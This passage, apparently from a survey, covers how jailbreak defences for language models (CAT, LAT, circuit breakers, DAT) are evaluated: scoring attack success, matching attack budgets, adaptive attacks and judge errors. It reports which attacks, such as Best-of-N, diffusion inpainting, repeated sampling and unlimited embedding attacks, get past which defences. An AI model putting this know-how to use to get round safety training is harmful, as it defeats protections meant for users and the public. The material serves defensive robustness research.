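On Qwen2.5 7B, DACE reduced PAIR's ASR on HarmBench from 44.4% to 17.8%, while MAGIC, an earlier co-evolution method, reduced it to 25.3%. Multi-turn attacks still succeeded on 79.1% of behaviours with DACE, down from 94.9%. Yu and colleagues compared DACE with other co-evolution methods and with inference-time defences, but not with CAT, LAT or representation rerouting, so these results don't show how it ranks against those three.

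### What else differs between the methods

The table below lists what else differs between the methods besides their central ideas. It gives the main published recipe for each method, except that the adapters for CAT come from Fu and Wang's version and those for targeted LAT and DAT come from Chen and colleagues' comparison. Chen and colleagues gave every method the same base models and adapter settings, which removes the differences in the last two columns. When a comparison uses published models instead, they can differ in every column. For example, a test of the published rerouting and LAT models for Llama 3 also compares a retain set that includes XSTest with one that doesn't.

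| Method | Harmful data | Retain data | Loss on harmful data | What training updates | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 180 GCG attacks, updated during training | UltraChat | Away and toward, with one fixed refusal | Model weights, with no adapter in the algorithm | Mistral 7B before chat training |
| CAT | HarmBench training behaviours | UltraChat | Away and toward, under embedding shifts | LoRA on embeddings and part of attention | Chat models, mostly 7B to 8B |
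| Targeted LAT | Requests modelled on AdvBench | UltraChat | Away and toward, under embedding and activation shifts | LoRA on all layers | Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct |
| Representation rerouting | Requests and answers from an uncensored model | UltraChat and XSTest, plus refusals for Llama 3 | Cosine similarity to the original activations | LoRA on layers 0 to 20 | Mistral 7B Instruct, Llama 3 8B Instruct |
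| DAT | 1,600 diffusion prompts for HarmBench training behaviours | UltraChat, with a KL penalty | Away and toward without cut-offs, under embedding shifts | LoRA on all layers | Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct |
| ER-CAT | HarmBench training behaviours | UltraChat | CAT's loss at a lower weight, plus the singular-value penalty | LoRA on embeddings and part of attention | Six chat models, 2B to 8B |
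| Target-free LAT | 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench and AdvBench | UltraChat and borderline OR-Bench requests, with a KL penalty | Toward only, under many activation shifts | LoRA on all layers | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B Instruct |
| DACE | 15,000 harmful requests, rewritten by the attacker | 15,000 harmless requests, also rewritten | Reward from a safety classifier | Defender, by reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |

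## Which attacks are counted: average and worst-case success

Evaluating a robustness method involves choosing which attacks to run and how to combine their results. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, sorts 34 published attacks into seven families, including gradient-guided search, random changes to the text, and conversations that steer a model over several turns. Papers on robustness training use only a few of these attacks. Hu and colleagues tested DAT with five attacks, and *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) used seven. The two lists share only GCG, PAIR and the unaltered request.

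### Three ways to summarise a suite

Suppose a suite has $m$ attacks and the test set has $n$ behaviours. Let $s_{ia}$ be 1 if attack $a$ breaks behaviour $i$, and 0 otherwise. The per-attack, mean and best-of-all ASR are then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_a=\frac1n\sum_i s_{ia},\qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{mean}}=\frac1m\sum_a \mathrm{ASR}_a,\qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}}=\frac1n\sum_i\max_a s_{ia}.$$

The per-attack ASR measures how well a model withstands someone who uses that attack. The mean corresponds to an attacker who picks one attack from the list at random, and best-of-all to an attacker who tries every attack on the list and can tell when one has worked.

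Best-of-all ASR is at least as high as the highest per-attack ASR and at most the sum of the per-attack ASRs. If five attacks each break 10% of behaviours, the mean ASR is 10%, while the best-of-all ASR can range from 10%, if they all break the same behaviours, to 50%, if no two attacks break the same behaviour.

### How one attack changes the ranking

Hu and colleagues ran their suite on Llama 3 8B Instruct and on versions of it trained with different methods. They used the 100 behaviours of JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. "Direct" means sampling 1,000 responses to the unaltered request. "Inpainting" uses 1,024 prompts from a diffusion language model. The two columns of means are calculated from their per-attack results, and all figures are percentages.

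| Model | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Mean without inpainting | Mean of all five | Best-of-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness training | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 50.3 | 59.8 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 4.3 | 21.0 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 6.3 | 23.8 | 94 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 20.3 | 34.6 | 94 |
| MixAT-GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 2.5 | 17.4 | 77 |
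| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 36 |

Circuit breakers have the lowest ASR under GCG, ahead of DAT, but by far the highest of the five trained models under Best-of-N. Two other evaluations found a similar contrast for circuit breakers. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger et al., 2025) reports 8% under GCG and 77% under Best-of-N, and *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch et al., 2026) reports 7% and 55%. The pattern is therefore repeatable, although all three teams overlap and used the same toolbox and released model.

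Averaged over the four attacks other than inpainting, MixAT has the lowest attack success rate at 2.5% (10 of 400), followed by CAT at 4.3% (17 of 400) and DAT at 4.5% (18 of 400). CAT and DAT therefore differ by a single success. Adding inpainting puts DAT first at 10.0%, ahead of MixAT at 17.4% and CAT at 21.0%. DAT would overtake MixAT if inpainting had a little over 4% of the weight in the average. Including inpainting as one of twenty equally weighted attacks would be enough if the other nineteen had the same average as these four.

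The best-of-all column combines five attacks but mostly repeats the inpainting column. The two columns are identical for CAT, LAT and MixAT, so the other four attacks succeeded on no behaviours that inpainting had missed. They added two for circuit breakers and four for DAT. DAT's large lead therefore depends on one attack, whose prompts come from the same generator as DAT's training prompts. Limbach and colleagues later found a bug in the original inpainting code, since fixed, which may have affected these figures.

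Best-of-all can also hide differences between models. Hu and colleagues trained a version of DAT on the diffusion prompts without shifting the embeddings. Its best-of-all ASR was 88%, the same as CAT's. But Best-of-N succeeded against this version on 88% of behaviours and inpainting on 23%, while against CAT they succeeded on 0% and 88%. These opposite weaknesses are the paper's best evidence that the two parts of DAT complement each other, and only the per-attack results show them.

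### Model-specific and data-specific attacks

Hu and colleagues give a reason to weight inpainting more heavily than as one attack in five. They call a prompt data-specific if it is likely to precede harmful text in ordinary language. Models learn from much of the same text, so such a prompt should work on many of them. A model-specific prompt is unlikely to precede harmful text in general but exploits a quirk of one model, so it should rarely transfer. They class inpainting as data-specific and GCG and Best-of-N as model-specific. If they are right, inpainting represents a large class of natural rewordings that the other attacks miss.

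Their evidence is a transfer test, in which they tried prompts made for Llama 3 8B on five other models, two of them with robustness training. Inpainting prompts transferred much better than GCG or Best-of-N prompts. Lüdke and colleagues report a similar test in more detail. The table compares GCG prompts optimised on Llama 3 8B, GCG prompts optimised on each target, and inpainting prompts, which are made without using the target.

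| Target | GCG optimised on Llama 3 | GCG optimised on the target | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 Mini | 29% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B with LAT | 0% | 20% | 98% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 7% | 8% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B with MixAT | 0% | 1% | 88% |

The results for Phi and LAT fit the distinction, because GCG does far better when it can optimise on the target. Qwen fits less well, since prompts optimised on Llama 3 broke it on 72% of behaviours, slightly more than the 70% on Llama 3 itself. Against circuit breakers and MixAT, GCG does almost as badly when it optimises on the target as when its prompts are transferred, so its poor transfer is weak evidence that the prompts are model-specific. When a transfer test includes robust targets, a low success rate can mean either that the prompts depend on one model or that the attack is too weak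 to break the target at all.

Best-of-N is harder to classify. It uses no information about the target model, and Hu and colleagues call it "model-unspecific" elsewhere in their paper. In Lüdke and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on every behaviour against all three models that had no robustness training. The procedure finds a working prompt for almost any model, although a particular scrambled prompt may work on only one. For ranking defences, the procedure matters more than the individual prompt because the evaluation runs it afresh on each model.

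The distinction also doesn't explain MixAT's result very well. Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT fails against inpainting because it trains on model-specific attacks such as GCG. But GCG prompts make up only 10% of MixAT-GCG's training mix. Another 45% are persuasive paraphrases in fluent English, which seem closer to data-specific attacks, and the rest are plain requests. Perhaps the paraphrases cover too narrow a range of wording.

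Hu and colleagues also trained one model on the 16 most effective diffusion prompts per behaviour and another on the 16 least effective. At equal helpfulness, the first resisted inpainting on 78% of behaviours and the second on 39%. They conclude that training prompts must be data-specific. However, they measured effectiveness on the target model, so the experiment can't separate prompts that reflect natural language from prompts that happen to work on that model. The safer conclusion is that inpainting finds weaknesses the other four attacks miss, which justifies including it but doesn't establish how much it should count.

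### The case for scoring the worst case

Dékány and colleagues introduced best-of-all scoring to this literature under the name "at least one" ASR. They describe it as the success rate of an adversary who uses every attack in the suite. An attacker needs only one attack to work, and different attacks can break different behaviours. On their Llama 3 8B model trained with MixAT-GCG, PAIR broke 3 of 40 behaviours, a related attack called TAP broke 2, and GCG broke 1. These six behaviours were all different, so best-of-all ASR was 15%, twice the highest per-attack ASR. The mean over all seven attacks was 2.1%.

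A mean also depends on how many attacks of each kind are in the suite. Adding an attack that always fails lowers the mean for every model without making any of them safer, whereas best-of-all can't fall when the suite grows. Averaging over all 34 attacks in Xu and colleagues' survey would give gradient-guided search and its relatives 26% of the weight, and random alteration, the family that includes Best-of-N, only 6%. Those weights reflect what researchers have published, which may have little to do with what attackers do. The main weakness of circuit breakers would barely affect this mean.

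### The case against it

Best-of-all success can only rise as attacks are added, so rates from different suites are not comparable. Dékány and colleagues reported 15% for MixAT-GCG, 40% for the released LAT model and 82.5% for CAT. In Hu and colleagues' suite, the rates were 77%, 94% and 88%. LAT was therefore 42.5 points better than CAT in the first suite but 6 points worse in the second. The behaviours and budgets also differed, and each team trained its own CAT model, so the choice of attacks isn't the only possible cause. Still, inpainting alone accounts for all of the 77% for MixAT-GCG and the 94% for LAT. A survey that copied best-of-all rates from the original papers would favour methods tested against few or weak attacks.

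The other objection is that best-of-all adds up the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless response with probability $\varepsilon$, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $N$ responses is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

Three of Hu and colleagues' attacks together produce 3,024 responses per behaviour. If one in 10,000 safe responses were wrongly flagged as harmful, a completely safe model would appear broken on about 26% of behaviours.

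In practice the judge's error rate varies. CAT has an ASR of 0% under both Best-of-N and direct sampling, so the judge flagged none of 200,000 responses. Judges seem to make most of their mistakes on particular kinds of output, so false alarms may affect some defences much more than others. That is worse for a ranking than a constant error, which would affect the models similarly.

Human checks suggest that judge errors are a serious problem. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people label responses that a judge had flagged as harmful. Best-of-N had the highest ASR in one comparison, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged responses that people also labeled harmful. They tested models without robustness training and warn that the output of circuit breakers may be even harder to judge.

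Limbach and colleagues checked that case by hand-labelling all 65 responses that their judge had flagged when inpainting attacked circuit breakers. The ASR fell from 36.7% to 11.7%, even though their threshold was stricter than Hu and colleagues'. This makes the most influential column in Hu and colleagues' table less certain, though it doesn't show that their 92% is wrong by the same proportion. Switching to a mean would only partly help, because each many-trial attack already counts any flagged response as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per behaviour instead of stopping at the first.

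### Why attacks adapted to a defence matter

Best-of-all ASR is a lower bound on vulnerability, provided the judge is right, although Hu and colleagues describe it as a lower bound on robustness. If the suite breaks 36% of behaviours, at least 36% can be broken, and an attack outside the suite might break more. The model's robustness is therefore at most 64%.

The gap can be large for a new defence, because the attacks in a fixed suite were usually developed against other models. A defence may stop these attacks by disrupting their search without fixing the underlying weakness. An adapted attack uses information about the defence, or feedback from it, to search in a way that still works.

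Limbach and colleagues measured the effect by training the inpainting attacker on feedback from each target, which requires only the target's responses and a judge's scores for them. On 40 behaviours held out from that training, the attack's ASR rose from 25% to 72% against circuit breakers and from 23% to 45% against LAT. The two defences had looked almost equally robust under the fixed attack. On the 60 training behaviours, the adapted attack's ASR was 62% against circuit breakers and 55% against LAT. LAT was therefore more robust to the adapted attack on both sets, by 27 points on the held-out behaviours and 7 points on the training behaviours.

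At the lower judge threshold that Hu and colleagues used, the adapted attack broke the original Llama 3 and both defended models on every behaviour, so a worst-case score could not rank them. Limbach and colleagues therefore also averaged success over all judge thresholds and all budgets up to 512 tries. On the training behaviours, the average was 0.82 for the original model, 0.79 for circuit breakers and 0.75 for LAT. By this measure, both defences protect only slightly against this attack.

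Adaptation doesn't guarantee a strong attack, either. When Limbach and colleagues trained PAIR's attacker model in a similar way, the attack's ASR rose on every target except circuit breakers, where it fell. Someone who tried only that attack would have concluded that circuit breakers withstand adaptation. Attackers trained on weakly defended models also did poorly against robust ones, so ranking defences requires adapting an attack to each one separately, with the same procedure and effort.

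## Attack budget: steps, queries, samples and compute

An attack that gets a thousand attempts at each behaviour will succeed on more behaviours than the same attack with ten. When two papers test their defences with different budgets, the lower ASR may simply reflect the smaller budget. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, does not rank jailbreak defences such as R2D2 and CAT because researchers have tested them with different budgets and different access to the model. To make budgets equal, an evaluation has to match steps, queries, samples and compute, and matching one can leave the others far apart.

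### Units of budget

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation step | One round of changes to the prompt | The amount of work in a round |
| Target query | One response from the model under attack | Gradients, attacker models, and prompts that the attack scores without generating a response |
| Sample | One response drawn from a given prompt | The cost of finding the prompt |
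| Forward or backward pass | One run through the network, to get probabilities or gradients | The length of the text and the size of the model |
| FLOP (floating-point operation) | One arithmetic operation | Human labour, prices and limits on access |

Beyer and colleagues counted what two common attacks use at their default settings. For each behaviour, GCG uses 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes, then samples one response from the target. PAIR uses up to 60 responses from the target, 60 prompts from its attacker model and 60 verdicts from a judge. At 500 tokens per generation, the target and attacker together make 60,000 forward passes. GCG therefore makes 60 times fewer target queries than PAIR but over four times as many forward passes.

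Forward passes also differ in how much compute they use. Each GCG pass processes many tokens of a candidate prompt, whereas a model generating text processes one new token per pass. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) measured both in FLOPs and found that one GCG step uses as much compute as sampling 92 responses of 256 tokens. A 500-step attack therefore uses as much compute as sampling 46,000 responses, yet researchers usually judge only the one response generated at the end.

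### Success within k samples

Suppose that each response to behaviour $i$ is harmful with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. All $k$ responses are harmless with probability $(1-p_i)^k$, so the expected ASR within $k$ samples is

$$\mathrm{ASR@}k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl[1-(1-p_i)^k\bigr].$$

Suppose defence A fails 1% of the time on every behaviour, while defence B always fails on 10% of behaviours and never on the rest.

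| Samples per behaviour | 1 | 10 | 11 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 63.4% |
| Defence B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A looks better up to ten samples, and B looks better from eleven onwards. Both rankings are correct. A suits a service that blocks users after a few suspicious requests, while B suits a model with public weights, which anyone can sample without limit.

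The ASR for one sample doesn't determine the ASR for many. A defence that fails 10% of the time on every behaviour has the same single-sample ASR as B, but reaches 65% within ten samples. Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect in Llama 2. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests under 49 decoding settings, which control how the model picks its next token. The ASR for one response stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but success within 49 responses rose with temperature, the setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but raised others from practically zero to a small probability that is enough for a success within 49 attempts.

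Models also differ in how fast their curves rise. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* includes a baseline that repeats 100 harmful requests without a jailbreak. With 5 queries per request, Vicuna complied with 58% of the requests and GPT-3.5 with 46%. With 80 queries, Vicuna complied with 98% and GPT-3.5 with 67%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 31. Llama 2's compliance rate rose only from 4% to 9%, which suggests that its failures are concentrated on a few requests, as B's are.

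### Single-trial and many-trial tests

A single-trial test usually scores one response from greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token. This makes the test repeatable, but it misses every less likely response. A model that would comply in three out of ten sampled responses can pass, and repeating the prompt produces the same refusal. Deployed chatbots normally sample their responses, so a greedy test can make them look safer than they are in use.

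Tests with many trials catch these less likely responses, but they also give the judge more chances to flag a harmless one. Their results aren't comparable with those of single-trial tests. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for GCG. Huang and colleagues' attack drew 392 responses per request and counted as a success if the highest-scoring response was harmful, while GCG had one response. If a request had a 1% chance of eliciting harm on each attempt, it would have a 98% chance of doing so at least once in 392 attempts. A fairer comparison could have judged GCG on responses to 392 of the 500 prompts it produces in reaching its final one.

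Repeated sampling is a strong attack by itself. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model with about as many attempts, though with a different judge. Many of the 160 requests break no usage policy, so the 83% overstates the danger. A more sophisticated attack still has to beat that rate to show that its sophistication helps.

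Success after many trials is also weak evidence that a prompt is reliable. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) resampled prompts that had worked once and got harmful responses only about 20% of the time. That rate is enough for an attacker who needs one answer, but someone who wants a prompt to publish or reuse would do better with an attack that uses more compute on fewer, more reliable prompts. Such an attack is also harder for a provider to notice than thousands of nearly identical queries.

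### Sampling during an optimisation attack

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues asked how an attacker with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between improving a prompt and sampling responses. They ran five attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on the first 100 HarmBench behaviours and saved every intermediate prompt. They sampled responses to these prompts at temperature 0.7 and scored them with StrongREJECT, a judge that rates harm from 0 to 1. From these saved results, they could calculate what any division of the budget would have achieved. More sampling raised ASR by up to 37 percentage points for the same compute, or reached the same ASR with up to 100 times less compute.

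The next table gives their GCG results. The "deeply aligned" Llama 2 was trained to return to refusing if it begins to comply.

| Target | 5 steps, 1 response | 5 steps, 50 responses | 250 steps, 1 response | 250 steps, 50 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11% | 44% | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 46% | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1% | 7% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 0% | 4% | 4% | 52% |

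After 250 steps, the two defended models look similarly robust when the judge scores one response, at 2% and 4%, but they are 41 points apart when it scores 50. Fifty responses after only five steps don't separate them, so the Llama 2 model's weakness appears only when the attack uses many steps and many samples. The two models have different origins, so this comparison is not direct evidence about the training methods. Gemma is 17 points safer than Llama 3.1 with one response and 8 points less safe with 50, though an 8-point gap on 100 behaviours is fairly uncertain.

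Step counts can also mislead because some evaluations judge a response at each step, so extra steps add samples. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues compared prompts from different stages of each attack and found that only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved their prompts. For the other attacks, extra steps may help mainly by adding samples.

### How far Best-of-N scales

Hughes and colleagues ran Best-of-N on 159 HarmBench requests, with up to 10,000 altered versions of each, and reviewed by hand every response their judge flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once without alterations, 41% within 100 altered attempts, and 78% within 10,000. The Llama 3 circuit-breaker model complied with 52% within 10,000 attempts, compared with 94% for Llama 3.1 8B, which has no such defence.

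They found that the curves for many models roughly followed a power law,

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N)=aN^{-b}.$$

When fitted to the first 1,000 attempts, the law predicted the final ASR with an average error of 4.6 percentage points across text, image and audio attacks, but it consistently underestimated high final ASRs. If the law held exactly, it would also show the budget at which the ranking of two defences reverses. The curves of defences with the same $b$ and different $a$ would never cross, so a test at any one budget would rank them correctly. If $b$ differed, the curves would cross at $N=(a_1/a_2)^{1/(b_1-b_2)}$. Hughes and colleagues found similar values of $b$ for many models, which is encouraging, but most of those models had no added robustness training.

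*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law. If each attempt to elicit a behaviour succeeds with probability $p$, the probability that $N$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^N$, which falls exponentially. An average over behaviours with very different values of $p$ falls more slowly, because the hardest behaviours take the most attempts to elicit. If the values follow a beta distribution whose density near zero is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}$, the average falls roughly as $N^{-\alpha}$ for large $N$. A power law can therefore come from the mix of behaviours in the test set. Other researchers reported that the curve turns exponential at large $N$, which *Escaping Alignment* attributes to the limited size of the datasets. With a finite list, the few hardest behaviours eventually determine the curve.

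Long forecasts are risky for robust models because they depend most on the smallest failure probabilities, which a short run measures worst. A behaviour with a 1% failure rate per attempt has a 37% chance of showing no failures in 100 attempts, and the data then look the same as for a behaviour that never fails.

### Matching target queries

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, gave 11 attacks the same budget of up to 100 target calls per behaviour. Every response from the target counts as one call, including refusals, warm-up attempts and each response in a batch. The run stops at the first success. They used the 200 standard HarmBench behaviours, the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 as the judge, and the same small attacker model for every attack that needs one.

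The ranking depended on the budget. On Llama 3.1 8B with five calls, TAP, a relative of PAIR that searches a tree of rewritten prompts, broke 60.5% of behaviours and Best-of-N broke 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N broke 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. Some attacks can't use a large budget. CodeAttack, which presents requests as programming tasks, runs out of prompts after eight calls because it has only eight fixed templates.

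Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target model can still differ in how much other work they do. The ReNeLLM attack needed 3.9 target calls on average across five models and succeeded on 98.7% of behaviours. But it may rewrite a prompt up to ten times before sending it, so it calls its attacker model much more often than PAIR does. He et al. therefore report attacker calls separately.

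They give two reasons for not converting everything to FLOPs. Nobody outside the company that runs a closed model knows how many FLOPs it uses per response. Attacks that use equal FLOPs can also send very different numbers of queries to the target, which matters because a provider can limit or ban an account that sends many suspicious queries but can't see what the attacker computes on their own hardware.

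Both objections are sound for attacks on commercial services. They are weaker for most studies of robustness training, which use open-weight models whose size is public. Counting target calls also has a serious gap in that setting, because *Fair ASR* covers only attacks without access to the model's internals. Its rule would count a default GCG run as one call and leave out the run's 256,000 forward passes. He and colleagues acknowledge that their unit does not account for response length, prices or the labour of writing templates.

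### Matching compute

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, used total FLOPs as a budget that doesn't depend on hardware. One attack, BEAST, originally stopped after a minute of running time, which allows more search on a faster machine, so they replaced that limit with a more consistent and more generous one. They tested five attacks on ten models and plotted ASR against compute. An attack based on random token changes had the highest average ASR, at 89%, followed by GCG at 28%, while PAIR reached 13%. The leading attack starts from a human-written template, and the FLOP total doesn't include the work of writing it.

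Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, developed this into risk-compute curves, which plot the share of behaviours broken against the average FLOPs used per behaviour, including those used by the target, any attacker model and the judge. A forward pass takes about $2NL$ FLOPs for a model with $N$ parameters and a text of $L$ tokens, and a backward pass takes about twice that. They summarise each curve by the compute an attack needs to break half the behaviours. They consider FLOPs the best common unit because FLOP counts don't depend on hardware or software and can be converted into time, energy or money.

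The study tested ten models with GCG, PAIR and a set of jailbreak templates, using ten random seeds and at most ten steps per behaviour. One pair, Qwen3-4B and SafeRL, bears directly on robustness training because SafeRL is Qwen3-4B trained further with reinforcement learning to make it safer. The study measured compute in TFLOPs (trillions of floating-point operations).

| Measure on HarmBench | Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
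|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR within ten steps | Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| | SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Compute to reach 50% | Qwen3-4B | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| | SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Under PAIR, the original model was harder to break than SafeRL with very little compute, but easier to break with more. A paper that tested only at ten steps would report a 23-point improvement without showing this reversal. Under GCG, SafeRL did worse at every level of compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that SafeRL's training covered natural-language attacks but left it vulnerable to strings of odd tokens.

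The GCG attack used ten steps with 128 candidates each, for a total of 1,280 evaluations of candidate prompts, or half a percent of the default 256,000. The result only shows that SafeRL is easier to break quickly with GCG, not which model would take longer to break in a full-length attack.

Measuring the budget in FLOPs also makes large models look more robust. GCG needed 20 times as much compute to break half the behaviours on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so the same number of attack steps takes roughly 14 times as much compute. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues divided compute by the number of parameters when they compared models, to avoid putting small ones at a disadvantage. This adjustment can change how two defences rank, but only if they use different base models.

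### Matching turns and retries

Attacks that spread a request over a conversation also have budgets for the number of turns, retries per turn, and restarts. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five such attacks on 159 HarmBench behaviours in two settings. In the abundant setting, each attack kept its original configuration and had up to 50 exchanges with the target. In the limited setting, each attack had at most ten exchanges, could retry each turn up to three times, and could not restart.

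| Attack | GPT-4o, abundant | GPT-4o, limited | GPT-5, abundant | GPT-5, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 56.6% | 31.8% |

Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming lost the most, which fits their design, since all three recover from refusals by backtracking or trying another approach. Crescendo and Foot-In-The-Door depend less on retrying. Each attack kept its own judge, so changes within a row are more reliable than differences between rows. The limited setting also tightened several rules at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

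The budget also changed how much safer GPT-5 looked than GPT-4o. Moving from the abundant to the limited setting widened the gap from 11 points to 35 under Chain of Attack, but narrowed it from 30 to 16 under ActorBreaker. A smaller budget can therefore exaggerate or understate the advantage of a more robust model, depending on the attack.

### A stronger test of circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues tested their circuit-breaker models against an attack that can change token embeddings by any amount, and reported an ASR of 15.7% for the Mistral model and 9.6% for the Llama 3 model. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) doubted these figures because such unlimited attacks succeed every time in other fields. They improved the search without using more compute, which raised ASR to 57.2% for Mistral and 51.7% for Llama 3. When they also judged 20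 responses per request, both models failed on every request. They checked 20 of the flagged responses by hand and found one false positive, for a request on which the attack had succeeded with other responses.

Nearly half of the increase required no additional budget. Zou and colleagues could have matched budgets exactly across defences and still reported a misleadingly low ASR, because the attack used its budget badly.

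The result refutes the claim that circuit breakers withstand unlimited embedding attacks. Three models without circuit breakers also failed on every request, so the test can't rank circuit breakers against other defences. Circuit breakers may still help against typed jailbreaks, since the test requires access to the weights. Schwinn and Geisler recommend it as a sanity check, which is how image researchers already use unlimited attacks.

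### Reporting a curve

Beyer and colleagues recommend that comparisons hold either the budget or the success rate fixed. A curve of ASR against budget allows both. At a given budget, the reader can compare success rates, and at a given success rate, the budgets needed to reach it. An evaluator who has judged $N$ independent responses to a behaviour, and found $c$ of them harmful, can estimate success within any smaller number $k$ without running the attack again:

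$$1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

For example, two harmful responses out of 100 give an estimated 19% chance of at least one harmful response in ten samples. Averaging these estimates over behaviours gives the curve. The formula doesn't apply to attacks such as PAIR, whose later attempts build on earlier ones, so the evaluator has to record when the attack first succeeded on each behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct a mismatched comparison afterwards unless they have kept very detailed logs, so it is worth saving every response and verdict in order.

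The curve needs a stated unit, maximum, decoding temperature and number of responses judged at each step. Attacks that use a second model or gradients need a second axis or a separate count, because no single unit covers both GCG and PAIR well. If the curves of two defences cross, the budget where they cross is more informative than either final ASR. Of the hypothetical defences above, A would be more robust up to ten samples per behaviour and B from eleven.

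## The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded

Attacks produce far more responses than people can read, so researchers use an automated judge to decide which attacks succeeded. Every such judge makes mistakes, and the attack success rate (ASR) includes them. If a judge errs equally often on every model, the ranking of defences usually stays the same. But robustness training can change how a model writes, and the judge may then make more mistakes on one defence than on another.

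### How judge errors change ASR

Researchers usually check a judge against human labels. Recall, also called the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful.

Suppose an attack submits one response per behaviour, and a proportion $p$ of these responses is harmful. The judge correctly flags a proportion $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot p$ of all responses and wrongly flags $\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-p)$, so

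$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{measured}} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot p + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-p) = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,p.$$

If a judge has the same TPR and FPR for two defences, and its TPR is higher than its FPR, the safer defence still gets the lower measured ASR, but the gap shrinks. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a true difference of ten points is measured as eight.

The order can reverse when the error rates differ, as in this hypothetical case:

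| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| True ASR | 10% | 15% |
| TPR | 90% | 90% |
| FPR | 10% | 2% |
| Measured ASR | 18.0% | 15.2% |

A is safer but looks worse because half of its flagged responses are harmless. A difference in recall can have the opposite effect, making a defence look safer than it is because the judge has trouble recognising its harmful answers.

Precision also depends on how common harmful responses are. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% has a precision of 97% when 80% of responses are harmful, but only 8% when 1% are. The same judge can therefore be reliable on an undefended model and wrong about most of what it flags on a robust one.

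When an attack gets many tries at each behaviour, a small difference in FPR between defences can produce a large difference in ASR. With an FPR of 0.5% and independent errors, 100 tries produce at least one false alarm on 39% of behaviours for which the model never gave a harmful response. With an FPR of 0.1%, the figure is 10%, so two perfectly safe models could appear 30 points apart. Missed responses matter less in such tests, because a successful attack goes uncounted only if the judge misses every harmful response to that behaviour. A judge that misses half of harmful responses would miss five out of five only 3% of the time. Real errors are not fully independent, so these figures are only a guide.

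### What each judge counts as success

Some disagreements between judges come from their definitions of success.

| Judge | How it works | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | Searches the response for a fixed list of phrases | Any response that contains none of them |
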